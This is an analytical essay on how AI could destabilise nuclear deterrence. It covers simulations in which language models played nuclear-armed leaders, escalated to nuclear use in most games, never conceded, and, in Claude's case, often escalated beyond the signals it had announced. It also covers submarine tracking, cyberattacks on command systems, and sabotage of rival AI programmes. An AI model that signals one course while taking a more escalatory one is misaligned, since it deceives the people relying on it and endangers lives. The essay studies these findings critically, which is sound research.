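Analysts have usually struggled with missing or ambiguous information. Generative AI could also give them too much speculation. An analyst might have four photographs of a missile base and 500 detailed AI-generated stories about what the rival will do next. The stories contain no new information about the rival, but they may seem to.

Planners have long written scenarios to prepare for surprises. A scenario describes something that could happen, while a forecast estimates how likely it is. A language model can make a scenario look like a forecast by adding a probability and a realistic animation to a story it has just generated. Officials may then treat an unlikely route to nuclear war as a normal planning assumption simply because they have seen it often.

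Officials can also overestimate a risk by judging scenarios one at a time. Suppose a model describes 20 scenarios that end in a Chinese nuclear strike over Taiwan, and an official gives each a seemingly modest 3% chance. If only one of them can happen, he has put the chance of a nuclear strike at 60%. If he had first settled on a total of 2%, each scenario would have received 0.1% on average. Officials should therefore estimate the total before they read the scenarios.

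A second concern is that software will interpret an ambiguous act as hostile. In 2025 Iran responded to American strikes with an attack on a US base in Qatar that was calibrated to avoid casualties. Human analysts could recognise the restraint because they knew the political context. A program that recorded only missiles fired at an American base might have classified the attack as escalation. Researchers could test whether a current system would make this mistake.

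The third concern arises when both rivals use such programs. One state's program warns of an attack, so the state disperses its aircraft. The rival responds by moving its launchers, and the first program counts this movement as confirmation. If the rival would have moved them in response to the aircraft whether or not it planned an attack, the movement is no evidence of its plans. But a program trained to treat such movements as four times as likely before an attack would raise a 10% estimate of the chance of attack to 31%. Its designers would have to train it to recognise responses to its own side's moves.

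These arguments are theoretical, and people made all three mistakes before language models existed. The KGB built much of the same loop with officers and a simpler computer. A model can produce peaceful explanations as easily as hostile ones if someone asks for both. Asking for both matters because models learn from writing about war, and historians have written far more about escalation than about crises that ended quietly.

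### Fabricated recordings

AI can also produce video or audio of a leader saying things he never said. A fake recording of a president ordering a strike could come from a rival, a third country or a private group that wants to start a conflict. To check a recording, officials can look for independent evidence, such as matching military movements, and ask the other government, though a denial alone would prove little. Officials who expect fakes may also dismiss a genuine warning or offer to back down. The European workshop introduced fabricated recordings in its second round alongside other disruptions, so researchers can't isolate the recordings' effect.

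### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

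On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the other side's cities. When a model chose a nuclear option, the simulation sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

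The table gives the results for each model's 14 games. The last three columns show the share of games in which the model reached a given level on Payne's scale.

| Model | Actions that matched signals | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

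Claude's signals were most reliable at low levels of escalation, where its actions matched them 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, where the nuclear options begin, 70% of the time it escalated further than it had signaled. A rival that had learned to trust its signals early in a crisis would have misjudged it later, when a mistake could do the most harm.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to count every game in which a player reached limited nuclear use or any higher level on the scale. Threats against cities rank above limited use, so a model could meet that threshold without firing a weapon. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

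No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions or retreats. Their mildest choice was to return to their starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won six of its eight games when there was one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent first strike, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

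These results come from three models playing one game whose rules favoured escalation. The player that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after someone had reached the level of nuclear use, which gave players a reason to reach that level. According to the instructions, whoever struck first in the first-strike story would probably survive and dominate, while players who backed down in some other stories would lose their allies. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon to gain ground doesn't win by reaching a territory score of five, and has to live with the deaths and the rival's response.

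The rules don't explain everything, since all the models could have made concessions. In a scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But no people played the same game, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding. He argues that such simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning before anyone relies on them.

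### What other tests found

Two later studies were designed differently from Payne's games, but they help to show how much such results depend on the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a fictional conflict. Only the models' side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

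The language of the question made a large difference to some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% and 17%. Telling it to reason in Japanese about an English question also cut launches sharply. But even telling it to reason in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

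*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the larger study. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, then ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In each escalation scenario, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

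The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Nuclear use was rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

These rates look much lower than Payne's 95%, but a game offers many chances to escalate. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 choices across both players. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 46% of games would include it. The number of turns could therefore account for part of the gap. The rest may come from the rules, the stories, the way the models responded to each other, or the different versions of the models.

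Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five runs produced the same answer for only 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asks once and gets a confidently worded answer can't tell whether four more runs would produce the same one. Asking five times takes little effort, and a three-to-two split would be a reason not to rely on any of the answers.

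The effect of the country's name may matter more to a government trying to understand a rival. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the situations were otherwise identical. This could reflect real differences in strategy or a stereotype in the training data, and the study was not designed to distinguish between the two. Jensen and colleagues also cite an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. An analyst who asks a model to play the rival should run the same crisis again with a different country's name. If the answer changes, she should try to identify the assumptions about the rival behind the model's answer and check whether she has evidence for them.

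Max Lamparth and colleagues, whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, compared AI models with national security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the scenario changed. This is a reason not to use a model in place of a human rival in planning, but the result may not apply to nuclear decisions.

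### Whether a leader would defer to a machine

One objection is that no leader would let a program decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision. Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep it, since they guard their power and would have to answer for the result. Payne himself says that no one proposes giving nuclear decisions to language models.

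The objection is probably right about the final order, but, like the Biden–Xi statement, it doesn't cover the software that shapes what the leader sees. Suppose a program condenses 40 intelligence reports into one page and omits the view of three analysts that the rival's launchers were on a routine exercise. The president reads the page, asks sensible questions and makes up his own mind rather than deferring to the program, but he doesn't know that it left anything out. His staff could reduce this risk by marking which passages came from software and attaching any dissent in the analysts' own words.

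A leader who is proud of never deferring to machines may also reject a correct warning that he has misread the rival. He might accept a program's assessment when it describes a threat he already believes in, but dismiss it because it came from a machine when it indicates that the rival's launchers are on exercise.

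## Deciding whether the nuclear deterrent is at risk

Estimates of a rival's AI and intentions matter most when a leader uses them to judge whether their own country's nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back. A leader who wrongly decides that they could not may unnecessarily attack or give field commanders launch authority. A leader who makes the opposite mistake may enter a crisis with a deterrent that no longer works.

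### Finding launchers and submarines

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists several hard things an attacker must do at almost the same time to disarm a nuclear state. The attacker must stop the state from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons. AI would probably help most with submarines and mobile launchers, because the attacker already knows where the silos are.

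Russia and China both have mobile launchers. Drones could watch them for long periods, radar satellites can image them through cloud and at night, and software could combine the results quickly. But the attacker's weapons would still take time to arrive. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the attacker loses sight of it when the attacker's missile is launched. After 30 minutes the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The shorter flight would cut the area to about 80 square kilometres, even without better software. The area would be smaller still if the launcher had to stay on roads, or if the missile could receive new coordinates in flight.

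Submarines are harder to find. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Navies could also place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and send underwater drones to follow whatever the sensors detect. The US Office of Naval Research has run a programme, Task Force Ocean, to collect ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

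False alarms are one of the main difficulties in finding submarines. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and an attacker divides the world's oceans into a million patches, each about 19 kilometres across. The attacker's software detects a submarine 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in one empty patch in a thousand. A single sweep would produce nine real detections and about 1,000 false ones. If better AI cut the false alarm rate to one patch in 100,000, there would be only about ten false detections, and drones could check every detection. These figures are invented, but they show why better software could matter a great deal if the sensors were good enough.

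Sensors are currently a serious obstacle to tracking submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that underwater drones are small, have limited power, and would have to stay quiet for long periods to avoid being found. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that navies would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

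An attacker also has to sink every submarine, since one survivor could destroy many cities. If five are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each, its chance of sinking all five is 59%. To have a 95% chance of sinking them all, it would need about a 99% chance against each.

James Fearon, whose theory of costly signals appeared earlier, doubts that any attacker could be confident of such figures. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. An advanced AI could simulate the attack, but its makers could not check the simulation. He also cites Geist's argument that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

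The defender can make its forces harder to target by building decoys, choosing its launchers' routes at random or keeping bombers in the air. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. AI can help with hiding as well as searching. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the American armed forces to look for uses of AI that exploit deception and cyber resilience.

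### Disrupting nuclear command

An attacker could instead leave the weapons alone and try to stop the launch order from reaching them. AI that finds software flaws quickly would help. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse or delay it, or make its operators trust it less. Fearon points out that the victim would eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. He thinks states can protect themselves by isolating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and by using strong encryption with printed code tables.

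The design of the command network also affects the risk of nuclear use. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. When many functions depend on one node, an attacker gains more by disabling it, so its owner has more reason to fear an attack. Schneider also thinks that complex networks and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems make inadvertent escalation and accidental nuclear use more likely. For example, a state might attack a radio relay to slow an enemy's tanks without knowing that the relay also carries nuclear orders.

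Cyberattacks on nuclear command are especially likely to leave two governments disagreeing about who is stronger. The Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* warns that such attacks give states a rational incentive to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. If a state secretly knows of a flaw in its rival's launch system, both may stand firm, because the state expects the rival's weapons to fail and the rival expects them to work.

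A government can also lose faith in its command system when nobody has tampered with it. If a communications test fails, officers may be unable to tell an intrusion from a faulty part. Fearon thinks this doubt could make both sides a little less willing to start any complicated operation. But it could also lead a government to delegate launch authority in advance, so its forces could still retaliate if the network failed.

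### The first-strike threshold

A simple calculation shows how a false belief about AI could lead to an attack. Suppose a leader wants only to minimise his country's expected loss. Striking first costs L1, being struck first costs L2, and peace costs nothing. If he thinks the rival will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected loss of p × L2, while striking costs L1 for certain. He therefore strikes when

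p > L1/L2

If a leader would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the threshold is 0.9. The rival would retaliate so heavily that striking first makes sense only if its attack is almost certain. Suppose the leader wrongly believes that AI can find most of the rival's weapons, and that this has cut L1 from 90 to 30. His threshold falls to 0.3. If he puts the chance of an attack at 0.35, he strikes because he expects to lose 30 by striking and 35 by waiting, but he actually loses 90.

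| Believed cost of striking first | Believed cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 120 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.30 |

In this example, too much faith in one's own AI is more dangerous than fear of the rival's. Being struck first is already so terrible that a better enemy system can't make it much worse, and raising that harm from 100 to 120 lowers the threshold only to 0.75. But fear of the rival's AI can also raise p, because a leader who thinks the rival has found his submarines may conclude that the rival is more likely to attack.

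A little doubt can be enough to prevent the mistake. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the software works, in which case striking brings a loss of 30, and a 20% chance that it fails, in which case striking brings a loss of 90. His expected loss from striking is 42 and his threshold is 0.42, so he now waits at a believed chance of 0.35.

Fear of decline, by contrast, lowers the threshold for striking. If the leader expects a loss of 20 from peace, because the rival will grow stronger and force concessions, and believes L1 is 30, his threshold is only 0.125. He would strike even if he thought an attack unlikely, and his motive would be largely preventive.

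This calculation is a simplification. Real leaders can also disperse their forces, raise alert levels or telephone the rival, and most would hesitate to kill millions of people even if the calculation came out in favour of it. Nobody can measure the harms on a single scale. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying which beliefs could change a decision.

### A wargame on cyber weapons and nuclear command

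The best experimental evidence on these beliefs concerns cyber weapons, not AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and 56% were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

The teams faced two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region, claimed the region and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

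The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. A team with an exploit could attack the neighbour's nuclear command system, with a high probability of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch. A team with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour could do the same to it. Both descriptions used nearly the same words and left it unclear how long the effect would last.

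| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. The 115 teams were split into groups of about 29, so only about nine teams launched nuclear attacks in the second crisis. The gap between 21% and 11% could easily be luck. But all nine teams were in the half that had an exploit, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 500 if the exploit made no difference.

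Many players were more careful because they were uncertain about their own command system. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it led to greater nuclear restraint. No team's written plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Some players doubted that their weapons would work, which may explain part of the restraint. A real government that expected to lose its communications in an hour might instead use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

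In response to this vulnerability, some teams delegated launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyber intrusion alone could have started a nuclear war.

Players were much less cautious about their own cyber weapon, although its description contained the same uncertainties. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both. Some teams with both hoped to disable the neighbour before it could disable them. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included a cyber attack on nuclear command. Many players saw the cyber attack as less escalatory,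 partly because it was covert.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave the players an extreme weapon, a cyber exploit that they say would be unlikely to exist unless a state had built a very centralised command system with few backups. The players also faced no live opponent, and their two states were otherwise equal. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a real cyber weapon would lead to nuclear use. The results do suggest that people accept uncertainty about their own weaknesses more readily than about their own weapons.

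By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations about AI itself in which a rival great power's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. Players had at least ten years of national security experience and were unsure how far the rival had adopted AI, which the organisers varied randomly. The players may have seen no reason to change their plans because a general level of adoption is vaguer than a weapon that stops missiles from launching. Opinions of AI have also changed a great deal since the simulations took place in early 2023.

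### Misperception, caution or a real shift in power

Scholars who consider misperception the main danger can point out that a false belief is enough to cause harm. In the Kreps and Brundage collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one may attack to prevent it. Mueller adds that poor decisions by clever, fairly well-informed leaders usually play a large part in causing major wars.

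The harm can also come well before any attack. Pimpale expects that if major powers come to believe AI will weaken their deterrents, they will build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and challenge each other's satellites. They could do all of this while the tracking systems they fear are still being designed.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors neglect safety and security. The cyber wargame is also some evidence against Kreps's view, since the players' uncertainty about their own weaknesses mostly restrained them.

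Others think nuclear war is so destructive that leaders will stay cautious even when they misjudge each other. Suppose a leader would gain 20 points by disarming a rival, but lose 1,000 if a few surviving weapons destroyed his cities. He would have to be more than 98% sure of complete success for an attack to seem worthwhile. If his true chance were 50% and he wrongly believed it was 95%, he would still hold back, because only an error large enough to push his estimate above 98% would change his decision.

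Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. In an auction, a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons than the United States, but its nuclear forces make an invasion very dangerous. Fearon expects the same to be true against a country with much better AI. The wargame offers some support, since only 9% of teams in the second crisis used nuclear weapons, even though the enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

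This argument is strongest for a leader deciding in peacetime whether to start a war. In a crisis, he may believe his cities are in danger whether he attacks or waits, so the fear of losing them restrains him less. Fearon himself sees more risk in mutual fear during an intense crisis than in a planned surprise attack. A government that is cautious about using nuclear weapons may also still automate them or put them on higher alert, which makes an accident more likely.

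Pimpale makes the strongest case that a real shift in power is the greater danger. He thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. The country with the AI could then afford thousands of tracking satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles might also let it use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make its leaders less reluctant to attack.

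If a rival understood all this correctly, the danger to it would be real, and better intelligence would confirm that. Pimpale thinks the rival could build more weapons, but each might cost more than the attacker needs to spend to defeat it. The rival could also propose a treaty, which the leading state would have little reason to sign, or try to sabotage that state's AI before the gap grew too wide.

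The forecast of a tenfold saving is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on making and launching their products, and the rest on research, development and administration. Even if AI eliminated those other costs, the total would fall only to between a third and a half of today's. Reaching a tenth would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that parts could become much cheaper too. For example, a satellite's orientation sensor can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

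Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. If only one in 20 were close enough to stop a particular missile, stopping it would cost $2 million instead of $100,000, and the missile would again be cheaper than the defense. Fearon adds that a desperate state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, perhaps by smuggling them into the attacker's country or hiding them on the seabed.

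For now, misperception seems the more pressing danger. It could happen with existing technology, and experienced people in the wargame readily trusted a weapon that might not work. Fearon is probably right that such trust would rarely lead to a surprise attack in peacetime. Pimpale's scenario would require huge fleets of satellites and interceptors, which other countries could watch being launched over several years. Until they appear, a leader who believes that AI has already made his submarines easy to find is probably mistaken. A secret flaw in his command system is harder to rule out, because an enemy could exploit it without building anything visible.

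### What confidence in retaliation changes

Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of an accident from a faster but less reliable system in return for a better chance of retaliating. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack has little to gain from such a system.

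This would fit what is publicly known about several countries. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear system. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted by automation than states with safer arsenals. A drone that stays at sea for months might make a small arsenal harder to destroy, but it would have no crew to question a mistaken order.

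Other motives could lead to the same choice. Horowitz notes that authoritarian rulers often distrust their own soldiers and might prefer machines that can't disobey. If a ruler automated his launch system, outsiders would have trouble telling whether he feared a foreign attack or a mutiny.

The wargame gives Horowitz's claim some support, since the teams that turned to automation and delegation often did so to protect their ability to retaliate. But confidence in their ability to retaliate did not make teams cautious in general. The teams with an exploit and no vulnerability had the best reason to trust their own forces, and they used nuclear weapons most often. Horowitz's claim covers only the risks states take when they add AI to nuclear systems, so a secure state may keep its own launch procedures safe and still attack its rival.

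If he is right, a country that boasts about tracking its rival's submarines may push that rival into automating its launch system. The boasting country would then face a greater risk of accidental attack, even if its boast were false.

### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A government that expects a rival's AI to ruin its nuclear deterrent might try to stop that AI now. Mueller describes possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The attacker could use anything from missiles to sabotage that looks like an accident.

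*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework of the variables that affect the risk of such an attack and applies it to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly already has powerful AI to fight with, while a state that is falling behind would be attacking a stronger opponent. The newsletter Import AI emphasises the link they draw between the risk and leaders' beliefs about how powerful AI will be.

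Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks a rival's AGI would do his country 100 units of harm, that the rival has a 50% chance of building it, and that an attack has a 60% chance of stopping it. The attack would prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 units of expected harm. If the war would do 40 units of harm, he should wait. If he raises both probabilities to 80%, the expected harm prevented rises to 64 units and he attacks. That figure would shrink again if the rival could rebuild within a year, or if coming second in the race would do much less than 100 units of harm.

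Like Horowitz, Mueller thinks a state that expects to lose the race might prefer to catch up rather than attack. If China planned to copy American AGI, its spies would want the American laboratories to keep working. But he also notes that Japan chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat.

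Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their plan for mutual sabotage threats mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluated it soon after it appeared. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

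Poor intelligence damages this kind of deterrence in two ways. The first is that it can start needless wars. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that the available signs would raise an alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 20% of the time if it were not. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not close to superintelligence.

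Poor intelligence also removes a state's reason to hold back. In this example, holding back cuts a state's risk of being attacked from 80% to 20%. If the signs were no better than guesswork, the risk would be the same either way, and the state might as well race ahead. Sabotage can therefore deter only if each side can see what the other is doing, which Arnold doubts.

Jacob Stokes works at the Center for a New American Security, which published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. He said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on its data centres, according to a South China Morning Post story quoted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. Assessing what evidence would justify a strike is different from recommending one, but that may not reassure Chinese officials much.

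Small, deniable attacks may be harder to prevent than large ones. Mueller points out that the victim of a corrupted training run, unlike the victim of a missile strike, might not know who was responsible. A state losing the AI race might even accept losing its own second-rate programme to retaliation in kind if it could cripple the leading one. But a sabotage campaign could still escalate if the victim traced it.

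In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing to withstand a rival's AI instead of trying to stop it or win the race regardless of the consequences. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces. This threatens the rival less than sabotage does. It also weakens the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate permanently, and they see that belief as the source of the danger.

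Resilience can conflict with reassurance, because a rival may feel safer if it knows it could damage the leading country's AI in an emergency. Mueller thinks some measures largely avoid this conflict, such as backup facilities, which don't frighten rivals, and the ability to trace covert attacks, which helps to deter them. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, although he admits that the American government has little control over such claims. Technology companies talk about AGI far more than officials do, and they attract investment by making it sound as powerful as possible.

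## Choosing under time pressure in a nuclear crisis

Governments form beliefs about a rival's AI and intentions over months or years. When a warning system reports incoming missiles, a leader may have to act on those beliefs within minutes, with little chance to correct them first.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring a new network of Soviet early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the KGB was looking for signs of an American attack. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the alert was genuine, and he reported a malfunction.

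He later gave interviewers several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense to him. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He also cited a gut feeling, and admitted that he had thought the odds were about even. In the minutes after his decision, ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, found nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

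Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, though this is less certain than popular accounts often suggest. His superiors might also have doubted an alert about only five missiles, and they would soon have had another reason to doubt it when the radars detected none.

Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he believed that a real American attack would involve many missiles. This belief was sensible, but the satellites could not confirm it, and it could have been wrong, since an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at the enemy's leaders. His distrust of the system protected him from automation bias, but it could also have led him to dismiss a real attack.

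### What an alert means

The chance that an alert is genuine depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, then over a million days the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be genuine.

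In a severe crisis, the leader might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 20. A million days like that would produce 49,500 correct alerts and 9,500 false ones, so an alert would mean an 84% chance of attack. In general, if p is the chance beforehand and f is the false alarm rate, the chance after an alert is

0.99p / (0.99p + f(1 − p))

If the leader thinks that a rival's AI can fake alerts, and that this raises the false alarm rate to 10%, the 84% falls to 34%.

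| Chance of attack before the alert | False alarm rate | Chance of attack after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 34% |

The system's ability to detect real attacks matters much less. If it detected only 90% of them, the probability that the alert was real would fall only from 84% to 83%. Two governments with identical satellites could draw opposite conclusions from the same alert because only one expected an attack, or because only one thought its rival could deceive the satellites. A leader with a first-strike threshold of 60% would launch at 84% and wait at 34%.

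Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would lower the estimate. Suppose a real attack would begin with so few missiles only 1% of the time, while 90% of false alarms would show so few. Even a leader who had put the chance of a real attack at 84% should then lower it to about 5%.

A rival would seldom gain by convincing a nuclear-armed state that it was under attack. But it might fake alerts to teach the operators to ignore them before a real attack, and a third country or a private group might fake one to start a war. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente warn in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that AI-enabled deception can move faster than verification. A leader who hears this warning might become too sceptical of alerts. If he overestimates the false alarm rate when it is still 1%, he could read an 84% danger as 34%.

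Fear of a rival's AI can also make a leader more worried about an attack even when his warning system shows nothing. With the original system and an initial 1 in 20 chance of attack, a day without an alert leaves only about a 0.05% chance that missiles are on their way. If the leader thinks the rival can hide half of its attacks from the sensors, that chance rises to about 2.6%.

### Thinking fast

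Few people would work through such a calculation with missiles apparently in the air. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on feelings and habits, from slower, deliberate thinking. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott writes that fast thinking serves people well in most situations but fails in predictable ways when a decision depends on statistics. Time pressure makes people more likely to rely on fast thinking. A leader who hears that the system is 99% accurate may conclude that an attack is 99% certain, ignoring how likely an attack was beforehand.

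Information presented emotionally probably makes this worse. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* summarises an argument by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the technology policy scholar Herbert Lin. They expect people to process social media posts intuitively because the posts are short, visual and emotional, and they point out that social media spreads false information quickly.

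According to Daniel Post, Slovic and McDermott in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, fear leads people to see more risk and avoid it, while anger leads them to see less risk and take more of it. They asked military and civilian respondents to imagine a major military escalation against the United States. In the military group, 89% said they would feel high levels of anger and only 29% high levels of fear. People are not always good at predicting their own emotions, so this is weak evidence of how officers would feel in a real attack. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that the horror of nuclear war will automatically make everyone cautious.

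### Losses

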